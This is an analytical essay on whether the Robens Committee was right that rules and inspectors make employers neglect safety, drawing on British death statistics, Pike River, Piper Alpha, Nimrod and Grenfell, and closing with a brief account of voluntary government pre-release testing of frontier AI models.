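American meat plants come closer to what the Committee described. The Food Safety and Inspection Service, which regulates them, wrote in the 1990s that some plants had "relied heavily on inspectors to identify deficiencies on a daily basis" (FSIS). Its surprise reviews of 1,000 plants found that poor sanitation was the most common serious problem.

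Unlike factory inspectors, meat inspectors were often in the plant every day, so they could reasonably seem to have taken charge of cleanliness. Under the old system they were even responsible for approving some production decisions, according to Food Safety News' *25 years later FSIS final rule on pathogen reduction*. The model predicts displacement under these conditions, where an outsider checks frequently and catches many of the faults at little cost to the firm. After a serious food poisoning outbreak in 1993, the government required plants to write their own sanitation procedures and made them fully responsible for production decisions.

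However, the regulator made this complaint while defending a new rule. It did not measure what the plants would have done with fewer inspectors, and some might have been even dirtier.

The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had a similar complaint. Its inspectors issued 82,126 citations and orders at underground coal mines in 2009, and its head, Joseph Main, said that operators should find these violations themselves, "not left for MSHA to find" (MSHA (2010)). After an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, MSHA required mine operators in 2012 to look for and correct violations of nine important standards. The operators may have been leaving safety to the inspectors, as Main implied, or they may have found it cheaper to wait for a citation than to look for faults, which is how Kinnock explained similar behaviour in Britain.

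Telling these apart would require measuring what managers do and think. A Danish trial that started in 2021 was designed to do part of this by measuring motivation and the priority that workplaces gave to safety six months after an inspection, according to the trial registry Syfrah. But it compared inspections that included the usual amount of guidance with inspections that included more, and had no group without inspections.

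### Beliefs that every firm shares

The Committee was talking about beliefs that had developed over decades and spread throughout industry. None of these trials could detect such beliefs. If every American manager did a fifth less about safety because OSHA exists, this would be true of both the managers OSHA inspects and those it doesn't, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the drop. Most researchers also followed firms for only a few years. *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment* (Bondebjerg et al., 2023) found a fair amount of research on injuries and compliance but little or nothing on many other outcomes.

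The Committee's theory that rules and inspectors made employers apathetic could still be true. Its proposal to stop visiting some firms regularly is easier to test, because it changes only the number of visits and keeps the inspectorate in place. The better studies suggest that a visit usually improves safety a little and sometimes has no effect, and they offer hardly any evidence that it does harm. If the theory is right, fewer visits might eventually help, but only after managers noticed that inspectors had stopped coming and decided to do the work themselves, and workers would have less protection until then.

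## What happened to workplace safety after 1974

If the 1974 Act changed habits across the country, decades of national statistics should show the effect. In 2014, HSE reported that deaths at work in Britain had fallen by 85 per cent since 1974, from more than 650 a year to 133, according to HVP Magazine's *Fatality figures at record low after 40 years*. Injuries had fallen from 336,701 to 78,222, and HSE said this showed the Act's impact.

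A fall from 650 deaths to 133 is 80 per cent. The 85 per cent figure probably refers to employees alone, since the 1974 count left out the self-employed and the later one included them. The injury figures are even less reliable, because in 2012 employers stopped having to report injuries that kept someone off work for only four to seven days.

### The death rate

The figures below come mainly from HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) and from older HSE counts in Statista's *Number of fatal injuries to workers in Great Britain* (2023). The 2018/19 figures come from myosh's *UK key workplace safety statistics released by HSE*. The rates up to 1988/89 are for employees, and the later ones are for all workers.

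| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 (employees only) | 651 | About 2.9 |
| 1981 | 495 | 2.1 |
| 1987/88 | 445 | 1.7 |
| 1988/89 | 609 | 2.4 |
| 2018/19 | 145 | 0.44 |
| 2025/26 (provisional) | 126 | 0.37 |

The jump in 1988/89 came from the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. The Robens Committee's total of 985 deaths in 1970 doesn't belong in this series, because it included merchant and fishing crews.

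Alan Spence, a former chief statistician of HSE, analysed the trend in 2022 for Ashton and colleagues' history project. He found that the death rate fell by 88 per cent between 1974 and 2019/20, or 4.8 per cent a year. Nearly all of the fall happened before about 2010, after which the rate was broadly flat. HSE now thinks the rate has kept falling, but more slowly.

The series also leaves out most deaths caused by work. HSE estimates that past exposure to dust and chemicals at work causes about 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, roughly a hundred times the number of fatal accidents. Many of these people breathed in asbestos before the 1980s, so their deaths are little evidence of how well the present system works. Because of the same delay between exposure and death, nobody will know for decades how well the system controls today's exposures.

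### Would deaths have fallen anyway?

The death rate was already falling before the Act. According to older official figures, it fell from 5.6 per 100,000 employees in 1961 to 3.6 in 1971. Spence calculates that deaths fell by 3.5 per cent a year in the 1960s. At that pace, the rate would have fallen by about 80 per cent over the next 45 years. It actually fell by 88 per cent, which meant about 40 per cent fewer deaths a year by the end of the period than if the earlier pace had continued.

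However, the result depends heavily on how one measures the earlier trend. Spence averaged several years at each end of a period. If one compares only 1961 with 1970 in the Robens Committee's table, deaths fell by 4.3 per cent a year. Had that rate continued, deaths would have fallen by 86 per cent, so the Act would explain almost none of the actual fall. But little of the improvement in the 1960s came from factories.

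The timing is some evidence that the Act made work safer. Deaths of employees fell by almost a third between 1974 and 1980, faster than in the 1960s. They then almost stopped falling, with 495 deaths of workers in 1981 and 471 in 1985. But 1980 was a recession year, and injuries tend to fall in recessions, partly because firms take on fewer inexperienced workers.

Spence also notes that non-fatal injuries rose by 1.2 per cent a year in the 1960s and fell by 4 per cent a year from 1986/87. These figures are weak evidence of a dramatic change, because accident reports in the 1960s were very incomplete and he had no usable figures for the first twelve years of the new law.

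### Fewer people in dangerous jobs

In the late 1960s about 150 people a year died in British mines and quarries, roughly as many as died each year in all British workplaces in the late 2010s. Manufacturing employed 26.9 per cent of workers in 1974 and 7.6 per cent by 2016. A country that closes its pits and foundries will have fewer deaths at work even if no employer becomes more careful.

The best attempt to measure this is a 2005 study that HSE commissioned from the Warwick Institute for Employment Research. As Spence reports, the rate of non-fatal injuries fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003. The researchers would have expected a fall of about 20 per cent from changes in people's occupations alone, so the shift to safer jobs explains some 60 per cent of the improvement. After allowing for that shift, the rate fell by only about 1 per cent a year, and this remaining fall is the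 combined effect of everything else, including the Act.

The study did not cover deaths or the years just after 1974, when the Act might have had the most effect. Construction would be a useful test, because its share of employment fell only from 7.4 to 6.5 per cent. Spence suggested studying it in future research.

The other causes are harder to separate:

- **Technology and medicine.** Newer machines are often safer, but the Act may have helped to bring this about, since it placed duties on manufacturers. Better emergency care also turns some deaths into injuries.
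- **Liability insurance.** It became compulsory too close to the Act for national figures to tell them apart, but its effect was probably small because premiums gave employers only a weak incentive.
- **Unions.** Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl, in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995), found fewer injuries in British manufacturing plants where unions chose the workers' members of safety committees than where managers decided safety matters alone. Well-run firms may be more willing to accept such committees, so this isn't proof that the committees prevented the injuries.
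- **Inspection.** The better North American trials suggest that a visit reduces injuries by up to about 10 per cent for a few years. In a country where most workplaces rarely see an inspector, visits alone could not have produced a fall of 88 per cent, though the threat of enforcement may have influenced firms that nobody visited.

### Countries with different laws

If the Act was the main reason deaths fell, Britain should have improved faster than countries without a similar law. The table combines Spence's long-run trends with rates from HSE's *Comparisons of work-related fatal injuries between Great Britain and other countries* (2026). The HSE rates cover roughly the last decade and adjust for the mix of industries.

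| Country | Yearly change in death rate | Period of change | Recent death rate (Britain = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | −4.8% | 1974–2019/20 | 1 |
| Poland | −4.7% | 1975–2015 | 1.28 |
| Spain | −4.5% | 1980–2019 | 2.26 |
| France | −4.4% | 1974–2015 | 2.72 |
| Japan | −4.2% | 1979–2020 | 1.64 |
| United States | −1.1% | 1992–2018 | 4.42 |

Poland was a communist state for the first fourteen years of its data, and its death rate fell almost exactly as fast as Britain's. Germany's fell faster, by 7.2 per cent a year from 1990. Deaths in most of these countries probably fell largely because of something they had in common, such as safer machinery and the decline of heavy industry.

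Spence still concludes that the British system deserves some of the credit, particularly for non-fatal injuries. These fell faster in Britain than in France, Spain or the United States, but not faster than in Germany. He assumed, without examining their laws, that none of the other countries had a system like Britain's. European law later required risk assessments across the European Union, so the contrast with France and Spain weakened after about 1990.

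Britain's low death rate today is also weak evidence for the Act, because Britain already compared well with most industrial countries before 1974.

The United States is the most interesting comparison because its main safety law, passed in 1970, relies much more on detailed standards, although it also contains a general duty. The adjusted American death rate is more than four times Britain's and hardly fell between 2012 and 2023. Some of the gap exists because American figures include murders at work, some suicides and drug overdoses, and deaths of some volunteers. HSE could not remove these deaths from the figures. Even if a third of American deaths were of kinds that Britain leaves out, the American rate would still be about three times Britain's.

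This fits the Committee's view that detailed rules work badly. It fits Neil Kinnock's view about equally well, since American inspections are rare and fines are usually small. Laws of the Robens type also don't guarantee a death rate as low as Britain's. Australia and New Zealand both adopted them, and their adjusted death rates are 1.78 and 3.15 times Britain's.

### Which firms took responsibility

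National figures can't show whether managers did more about safety on their own initiative after 1974. Sandra Dawson, Paul Willman and colleagues studied firms in the chemical, construction and retail industries for *Safety at Work: The Limits of Self-Regulation* (1988). They argued that self-regulation needed both willingness and capacity. Senior managers had to treat safety as part of running the business, and the firm needed people with the knowledge and authority to act on it. Pressure from organised workers and inspectors helped keep managers willing.

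Large chemical companies were much more likely to meet these conditions than building sites, where many small contractors came and went. The conditions also became less common in the 1980s, as unions weakened, firms struggled in the recession and the government cut the number of inspectors. On this account, a duty to manage risk works best in firms that already have some reason and ability to manage it. The Committee's theory was more optimistic, because it held that removing excess rules would itself help to make employers less apathetic about safety.

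By 2011 politicians were more worried that safety law made firms do too much. The government asked Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, to review it. In *Reclaiming Health and Safety for All* (2011), he found no case for radical change. He thought the regulations were less of a problem than how people interpreted and applied them, sometimes going well beyond what the law required. He recommended simplifying the regulations and exempting self-employed people whose work posed no risk to others. Robens had complained forty years earlier that the law made managers passive. That complaint and the newer one about excess could both be true, since a firm can produce a lot of safety paperwork without thinking much about its main dangers.

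That same year, the government decided to cut HSE's planned inspections by about a third and to stop routine visits to many lower-risk workplaces. Its funding for HSE also fell sharply over the decade. Andrew Moretta, Steve Tombs and David Whyte argue in *The Escalating Crisis of Health and Safety Law Enforcement in Great Britain* (2022) that the decline in inspection and prosecution has left workers poorly protected.

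The death figures give this argument only limited support. The improvement slowed around the time of the cuts, but Spence dates the slowdown to about 2009/10, so the 2011 cuts cannot have started it. Deaths have not risen since, and apart from the pandemic years, 2025/26 had the lowest number on record.

The critics have a better case on health. Reported work-related stress, depression and anxiety rose by 131 per cent between 1990 and 2019/20, although people may also have become more willing to report them. Work-related illness as a whole fell by 28 per cent over the same period, but nearly all of the fall came before 2010. With fewer inspection visits, dust and chemicals could do a lot of harm before it appeared in any statistics.

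### New Zealand and the Pike River mine

New Zealand adopted the Robens approach and then let its mines inspectorate decline. Under the Coal Mines Act 1979, specialist inspectors visited large mines weekly and small ones monthly. They had a say in mining licences, and a manager needed an inspector's approval before carrying out a year's planned work.

New Zealand's Health and Safety in Employment Act 1992 required all employers to "take all practicable steps" to keep workers safe. When it came into force, the government repealed the old mining rules. Detailed requirements on hazards such as methane did not return until 1999, and the authorities never issued approved codes of practice for mining. The Robens Committee had expected regulations and codes to support the general duties, so New Zealand adopted only part of its plan.

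The inspectorate shrank at the same time. It had 20 to 25 staff in the mid-1990s, according to the Pike River Royal Commission's *Proposals for reform*. In 1998 the government moved it into the Department of Labour, several inspectors resigned, and only two transferred. From 2001 to 2011 it never had more than two inspectors, and at times only one, for about 1,000 mines, quarries and tunnels. Underground coal mines received an average of 8.7 inspections each in 1996/97. By the late 2000s the department's target was four a year.

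The department had reasons for this. Other bodies had taken over some of the inspectors' work, and mines still had more inspectors for their size than any other sector. But in February 2010, its steering group on mining warned senior managers that there could be another disaster. The group asked for a third inspector, but the department did not approve one.

On 19 November 2010 methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine on the west coast of New Zealand's South Island. Twenty-nine men died and two escaped. The Pike River Royal Commission's report describes a company short of money and desperate to produce coal. Pike River Coal had predicted more than a million tonnes a year by 2008, but had shipped only 42,000 tonnes in total. In September 2010 it began cutting coal with jets of water, a method known to release a lot of methane, before the mine had enough ventilation to handle the gas. In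 the 48 days before the explosion, workers reported methane at explosive levels 21 times and at lower but potentially dangerous levels 27 times, but the company did not heed the warnings.

The Royal Commission found that the directors had not made sure anyone was managing safety properly, and that the executives had not properly assessed the risks. It said mining should have stopped until the risks could be controlled.

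The Royal Commission was almost as critical of the government. Officials had assumed that Pike was a "best practice" employer, so they supervised it lightly. In April 2010, for example, an inspector told the manager that the mine's second exit was unsuitable. It was a 110-metre ladder up a ventilation shaft, which men probably could not have climbed in an emergency. In August the department asked for a new exit "as soon as possible", and in November the company promised one by the middle of 2011. Officials thought this was too late but took no further action before the explosion. The Commission concluded that they should have banned water-jet mining until there was a proper second exit, although it thought the lack of one probably made no difference to the men's survival.

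This was how the department normally worked. Inspectors made 2,969 negotiated agreements with coal mines between 2005/06 and 2009/10, and issued four notices prohibiting dangerous work from 2005 to 2009. They had no training, time or system for checking the company's own safety records, so they did not check them. When lawyers showed the inspectors examples of these records at the hearings, the inspectors were visibly dismayed.

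The Royal Commission thought the Act was right to place the main responsibility for safety on employers, but the department's officials saw this as "somehow reducing" their own responsibility to administer it. In New Zealand the state therefore left safety to employers, which was the reverse of what the Committee had feared. Pike's managers did not take charge of the risk either, even though they had fewer rules and inspectors. They had strong financial reasons to keep going, which is closer to Kinnock's explanation of neglect than to the Committee's.

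Pike River therefore shows that a broad duty can fail badly when nobody competent checks whether a firm is meeting it. The disaster doesn't show that the old law would have prevented the explosion. A mine fire killed four people in 1985, while the 1979 Act was in force. Scoop's *Final Report* (2012) notes that the Pike River inquiry was the country's twelfth commission of inquiry into coal mining disasters, and most of the earlier ones took place under older kinds of law. Inquiries study mines that explode, so we can't learn from them how many other mines operated safely with equally little supervision.

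A single case also cannot separate the effect of changing the law from the effect of losing inspectors. Robin Hughes, a former chief inspector of mines, told the inquiry that the explosion "had its origins in the repealing of the Coal Mines Act", according to Caruana's *NZ mines inspectorate an "ambulance"*. The Royal Commission disagreed and judged the 1992 Act "generally fit for purpose". It regarded Queensland and New South Wales, which had kept their mining regulations up to date, as examples of best practice. Australia's general safety laws also drew on Robens, so the comparison suggests that broad duties can work in mines if detailed rules and capable inspectors support them.

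The government accepted much of this. It set up a specialist unit for high-hazard industries in 2011. In 2013 Parliament created WorkSafe New Zealand, a separate safety regulator, and the government introduced new mining regulations, according to MBIE's *Responding to the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy*. A court convicted the company that year and ordered it to pay $3.4 million in reparation, according to *Disaster at Pike River*. In 2015 Parliament replaced the 1992 Act with one that kept the broad duties but also required company directors to take active steps on safety. New Zealand's adjusted death rate fell by about 2.6 per cent a year from 2012 to 2023. Britain's fell more slowly, but HSE found no statistically significant difference between the two declines.

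## High-hazard industries: where the state kept the power to refuse permission

The specialist unit that New Zealand set up after Pike River resembled one that the Robens Committee had proposed almost forty years earlier. The Committee distrusted rules and inspectors, but it wanted tighter control than Britain already had over plants where one accident could kill many people. For these plants, it was willing to let the state forbid an activity until the operator had permission.

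### Where the Committee wanted more control

By 1970 British firms were storing flammable and toxic substances on a far larger scale than twenty years before. At Feyzin in France, gas had escaped from a propane tank, drifted to a road 100 yards away and caught fire, and the explosions killed 15 people. In September 1970, while the Committee was at work, a fire at a depot in a built-up part of London threw burning gas containers towards nearby houses.

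British law dealt with such risks inconsistently. The Robens Report pointed out that Home Office specialists closely inspected quite small explosives factories, while a very small local authority could license a huge petroleum depot without employing anyone qualified to judge it. Planning controls did not fill the gap, because a firm could often start a dangerous process in an existing building without asking the planners. It rarely had to tell the Factory Inspectorate either.

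The Committee wanted the new law to allow licensing mainly for high-hazard installations, such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals, and for particularly hazardous work such as demolition. It also wanted powers to require approval before anyone introduced a new type of installation using flammable or explosive substances. A special unit, built around the explosives inspectors and the Factory Inspectorate's chemical specialists, would enforce these controls wherever an accident could endanger the public on a large scale.

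These proposals are in tension with the Committee's warning that licensing might encourage people to leave control to the licensing authority. The Committee's other objections, to general criteria and to the number of staff needed, largely disappear if the state licenses only a limited number of similar plants. But the warning still applies, because a nuclear operator can rely on the licensing authority just as a works manager can, and has more reason to, since the inspectors come every month.

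The two positions are still compatible, because displacement may be worth accepting. The Committee's account of apathy gives a good reason for the exception, though the Committee never made the connection. If managers neglect ordinary accidents because they hardly ever see one, they will think even less about an explosion that might happen once in a thousand years. The firm's losses are also limited to what it owns and what its insurance covers, however many neighbours the explosion kills. And the neighbours cannot take part in self-regulation, since they neither create the risk nor work with it.

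The Committee saw looser control in some places and tighter control in others as parts of the same policy. Its argument about apathy therefore applied mainly to the hundreds of thousands of workplaces that the state could not watch closely anyway. But the Committee did not explain how to stop a licensed operator from relying on its licence.

### Flixborough and the rules for major hazards

On 1 June 1974, while the Health and Safety at Work bill was still before Parliament, a badly designed modification to a chemical plant at Flixborough in Lincolnshire gave way. Tonnes of hot, pressurised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. The new safety authorities set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards to decide how to control such plants. Allison (1995) describes the committee's strategy in *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation*, an address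 he gave as head of HSE's offshore safety division. Operators would tell the authorities about their major hazards, then assess and control them. Planners would keep vulnerable people at a distance, and emergency plans would limit the harm if the controls failed.

The advisory committee also took up the question that Robens had left open. According to *The Development of Safety Legislation*, a lecture by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen (1996), the committee concluded in 1979 that strongly interventionist licensing tended to take responsibility away from the operator and discourage innovation. It preferred "supervised self-regulation". Regulations followed in 1984, partly because of a European directive. They required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to send HSE a written account of their major hazards and controls. HSE could keep demanding improvements until it was satisfied,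 but it did not formally approve the document, so an operator could not claim that the state had approved its safety arrangements.

Nuclear sites stayed under a stricter system. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, nobody may build and operate a commercial nuclear installation without a site licence, which the state grants only to a corporate body. The applicant also has to make its own case for the plant. The energy minister Norman Lamont said in a written answer in Hansard (1979) that the state electricity generator would have to submit a safety case with any application to build an American-designed reactor.

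Nuclear regulators hold that a licensed operator remains responsible for safety. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Improving Nuclear Regulation* (2011) states that the operator is responsible for safety and that the regulator's role is to assess what the operator does. ONR, Britain's current nuclear regulator, lets the duty holder decide what a safety case contains and how detailed it is. These statements of principle do not show that operators take that responsibility in practice.

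Licensing can also be a clumsy way to enforce safety, because a regulator whose only sanction is to revoke the licence may hesitate to use it. After the drilling rig Sea Gem sank in the North Sea, a 1967 report pointed out that the authorities had no other way to punish bad safety procedures.

### What Lord Cullen found on Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, tried to restart a pump that other workers had shut down for maintenance. Nobody had told them that a safety valve was missing from its pipework. Flammable condensate leaked out and exploded, and larger explosions followed. The disaster killed 167 men, and 61 survived. Cullen, who led the public inquiry, reached this account of the leak even though some of the key witnesses had died and most of the equipment was on the seabed.

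The Department of Energy had inspected the platform in June 1987 and June 1988. Vielvoye (1990), in the Oil & Gas Journal, quotes Cullen's verdict that the inspections were "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". They had missed clear-cut, easily found deficiencies. Cullen accepted that the inspectorate had too few staff and poor guidance, but he also questioned "in a fundamental sense" whether this type of inspection could ever show how well an operator was managing safety.

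Cullen was equally critical of the rules. The offshore industry still worked under the kind of detailed rules that Robens had attacked. "Compliance with detailed prescriptive Regulations was not sufficient to ensure safety", he wrote in his report, as quoted in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021). He also saw a danger "that compliance takes precedence over wider safety considerations", and that the rules would discourage good new ideas.

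Zotov's example is the platform's water spray, which the regulations required over the whole production deck. Pumps could lift only so much water from the sea, so covering the whole deck required fairly fine nozzles, which corrosion kept blocking. Workers cleared the blocked nozzles found at each inspection, but others had blocked by the next one. Only a few areas needed drenching, so a system for those areas could probably have used larger nozzles. A company that had asked where a fire was likely to start might have built a better system than the law required.

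However, the rule explains only why the nozzles had fine openings. Occidental, the American company that ran the platform, itself decided not to replace the pipework behind the blockages, which were a long-standing problem. It also decided to keep its diesel fire pumps on manual control while divers were working, despite a recommendation to change this.

Cullen's findings are the best later support for the Robens Committee, because they come from a long investigation of one disaster rather than from general impressions. They strongly support its complaints that detailed rules miss important causes and that firms can mistake compliance for safety. They give less support to its claim that rules and inspectors lead employers to take less responsibility for safety. In his 1996 lecture Cullen said that too much prescription "may detract from the responsibility which should be exercised by the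 duty-holder", which is close to the Committee's view but cautiously worded. The managers he criticised in 1990 were too easily satisfied that their own systems worked, which is different from leaving safety to an inspector.

Critics of weak enforcement could also find support in Piper Alpha. W. G. Carson, whose field study of factory inspectors the Robens Committee had recommended, later described "institutionally tolerated non-compliance" in the North Sea. According to The Conversation's *The oil industry has yet to learn lessons of Piper Alpha*, he meant that weak regulators ignored violations or agreed that production came first, and he predicted a major failure before the disaster. But there was some enforcement. The government's statement in Hansard (1990) says that Occidental had been successfully prosecuted for deficiencies found in inspections.

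Cullen wanted better inspectors and a stronger regulator, and he recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. He also wanted operators to do much more of the thinking about safety themselves. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

### How a safety case works

The first recommendation was that every operator should have to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Regulations put this into effect in 1992, and the procedure runs roughly as follows:

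1. The operator identifies everything that could cause a major accident, including fires, explosions, ship collisions and helicopter crashes. It estimates the risks and shows that its controls reduce them as low as is reasonably practicable.
2. The operator also shows that its management can keep those controls working, that it has arranged independent audits, and that people could shelter and escape in an emergency.
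3. HSE's specialists examine the case, and the operator answers their objections.
4. HSE decides whether to accept it. Without an accepted case, the installation cannot legally operate in British waters.
5. The operator must then follow the procedures it has described, and revise the case when circumstances change significantly. HSE checks that the operator is keeping to it.

For the water spray, an operator would have to work out where gas could leak and ignite, which equipment and escape routes needed water, and how much the pumps could deliver, then explain how it would keep the nozzles clear. An inspector could ask for test results or turn the system on. If half the nozzles were blocked, the operator could not defend itself by saying that the spray covered the whole deck.

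The operator's promises also become enforceable. Cullen noted that prosecutors can take an operator to court for not following its own safety case, and he called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". An operator that writes a vague case to avoid commitments risks HSE refusing to accept it.

The 1974 Act already made employers prove that they could not reasonably have done more, but only once a prosecution had begun. An offshore operator has to prove this before starting work. HSE can withhold acceptance if the operator fails to show that the platform is safe, without having to show that it is dangerous.

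| Activity | What the operator submits | Must the state agree first? |
|---|---|---|
| Most workplaces, under the 1974 Act | Nothing | No |
| Major-hazard chemical sites, under the 1984 regulations | Safety report | No, but HSE can demand improvements |
| Offshore platforms, under the 1992 regulations | Safety case | Yes, HSE must accept it |
| Nuclear sites | Safety case in support of a licence application | Yes, the regulator must grant a licence |

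Cullen wanted formal acceptance offshore because the hazards there were severe. The advisory committee of 1979 had feared that this kind of approval would shift responsibility to the state. Neither Cullen nor the committee had data on how operators responded to it. In the March 1991 debate on the disaster, the Energy Secretary John Wakeham reported Cullen's view that a regulator could not take direct responsibility for day-to-day safety management. The regulator was instead to probe the operator's assessments, audit its monitoring and test the results (Hansard, 1991).

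The power to withhold permission may itself discourage displacement. When a regulator rejects a bad safety case, the operator has to redo the work and earns nothing from an idle platform, whereas a tester who finds and fixes a firm's mistakes for free gives the firm a reason to stop looking for them. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea*, a BP manager said that failing to meet the new requirements could mean a shutdown with enormous commercial consequences. That was a much stronger incentive than the £40 fines of 1970.

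A safety case system works only if the regulator can tell a good case from a bad one. HSE received 216 safety cases by November 1993 and had two years to deal with them. Allison admits that progress was slow until HSE simplified its assessments and asked each operator to submit one model case first, to settle general questions early. This was sensible, but it may also have taught operators what a successful document looked like. He says the move from checking a list of requirements to judging a complex technical argument was a steep learning curve for both the regulator and the industry.

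### Judging a system by disasters that did not happen

HSE's 1995 *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* found that the new system had had a positive effect and had probably reduced risks, but HSE was assessing its own system after only three years. Charles Woolfson, a researcher at the University of Glasgow, wrote in the Times Higher Education that the rate of deaths and serious injuries had not improved significantly since Piper Alpha. He thought companies had exploited the idea of goal-setting to resist any specific target and were massaging their injury figures.

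Even if everyone trusted the injury rates, they would not show whether safety cases prevent disasters, since most injuries offshore have little to do with explosions. Major disasters are too rare for a count of them to show much either. Suppose an industry has a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and safety cases would reduce this to 2 per cent. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe would be about 67 per cent with safety cases and 44 per cent without them. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that safety cases had worked, even though they had halved the annual risk.

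Regulators have therefore adopted safety cases mostly because they found the argument for them persuasive. Thompson and Taylor recount in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* that the European Union extended the approach to its whole offshore industry after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Britain now also requires safety cases for space launches. Its aviation regulator, the CAA, tells launch companies in *Safety requirements* that once it has accepted a safety case, they must meet the standards they set in it.

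### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems had drawn it up with a Ministry of Defence team, while another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who reviewed the loss for the government, reported in 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. He concluded that proper care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. In passages reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he wrote that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that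 writing the case became a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise".

The ministry operated the aircraft and was supposed to understand its risks, but it accepted BAE's work with little challenge. Much of that work consisted of finding old design documents, with little fresh analysis. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* repeats the review's phrase that the ministry "outsourced its thinking". This looks like displacement of responsibility, but onto a contractor and a document instead of a government inspector. The Committee had similarly warned that appointing a safety officer might lead other people to feel less responsible.

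It is less clear that the safety case made anyone more careless. People had believed the Nimrod was safe long before BAE began writing the case, and they would probably have gone on believing it without one. The stronger criticism is that the exercise wasted the best chance to discover they were wrong. The Nimrod also lacked the separate regulator that Cullen's system relied on, which could refuse to accept a case. The ministry was largely checking work it had commissioned itself.

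Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but recommended calling them "risk cases". In *Zen and Safety Cases*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) repeats his advice that they should be short, easy to understand and "home-grown". Being home-grown matters most for displacement, because an operator that writes its own case has to think about its own hazards. The Military Aviation Authority's *Air System Safety Cases* still requires a safety case for every type of aircraft on the military register, on the ground that a simple risk assessment cannot show how the risks in a complex system combine.

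### Tall buildings after Grenfell

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread up combustible cladding that contractors had installed during a refurbishment. Building law in England already set goals, as the Robens Committee favoured. It required external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately and let the designer choose how, with help from official guidance. The local council's building control department was supposed to check the result.

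Sir Martin Moore-Bick's public inquiry found in its 2024 final report that the firms involved in the Grenfell Tower refurbishment had each tended to think someone else was responsible for the safety of the cladding. It also found that the cladding contractor, Harley Facades, had paid too little attention to fire, apparently because it believed that others on the project, and ultimately building control, would make sure the design was safe. A private firm seems to have taken less care because it expected public officials to catch its mistakes, which is more direct evidence of displacement than anything the Committee had in 1972.

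Building control officials did not check the design properly and did not catch them, so the firms were relying on a safeguard that was much weaker than it looked. The inquiry also found that manufacturers had dishonestly misled their customers about how their cladding and insulation behaved in fire. That was not apathy, and trusting firms to regulate themselves would not have prevented it.

Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, reviewed the building safety system for the government and reported in 2018. She found widespread confusion about who was responsible for what, and a habit of doing things as cheaply and quickly as possible. She proposed measures borrowed from the high-hazard industries rather than a return to detailed rules. These were named duty holders, a safety case for each occupied tower, and points at which work would have to stop until a regulator agreed it could continue.

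Parliament adopted most of this in the Building Safety Act 2022. In England the strictest controls apply to residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Since October 2023 a developer has needed the Building Safety Regulator's approval before starting to build and again before anyone moves in. Once people live there, those responsible for the building must assess the risks of fire and structural failure and explain in a safety case report how they are managing them.

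The regulator's early record shows that this kind of control can cause long delays. It was supposed to decide applications for new towers within 12 weeks, but by 2025 many developers were waiting most of a year. A House of Lords committee criticised the delays that December, and in January 2026 the government moved the regulator out of HSE into a separate body. Delay can be dangerous as well as expensive, because owners need the same approval before replacing unsafe cladding on an existing tower.

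The regulator said in its defence that many applications did not show how the building would comply with the law. Developers replied that nobody had told them clearly what to submit. Both were probably right. Under the old system, a builder could often start with an incomplete design and settle the details with building control along the way. The poor applications suggest that some developers had grown used to officials helping them complete their designs, and struggled when the new regulator would only refuse inadequate applications, not help to fix them.

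## How governments test advanced AI, and who is responsible for the result

No government controls advanced AI as formally as England now controls tall buildings. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier developers, mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready, although a state body may have tested it first.

Government testers mainly examine dangerous capabilities and safeguards. To measure a capability, they might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. They might also give beginners a laboratory task and compare those who have the model's help with those who don't. The difference between the two groups' results is called uplift, and methods for measuring it are still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from the American standards agency, asked for comments on draft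 guidance only in November. To test a safeguard, testers try to make the model answer requests it should refuse.

The tester's powers determine what happens after a bad result. An adviser can only report it, an inspector can order changes, and a licensing authority can refuse permission.

### Britain and the United States: advisers by invitation

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute is an adviser and cannot delay or forbid a release. Companies choose whether to give it access to their models, often before release.

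In November 2024 the UK and US AI Safety Institutes published the results of their joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined the model's biological and cyber capabilities, its skill at software and AI development, and its safeguards. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

The American body works on the same voluntary basis. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to models before release since 2024, and many other leading companies agreed to do so in May 2026. The body was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the Trump administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

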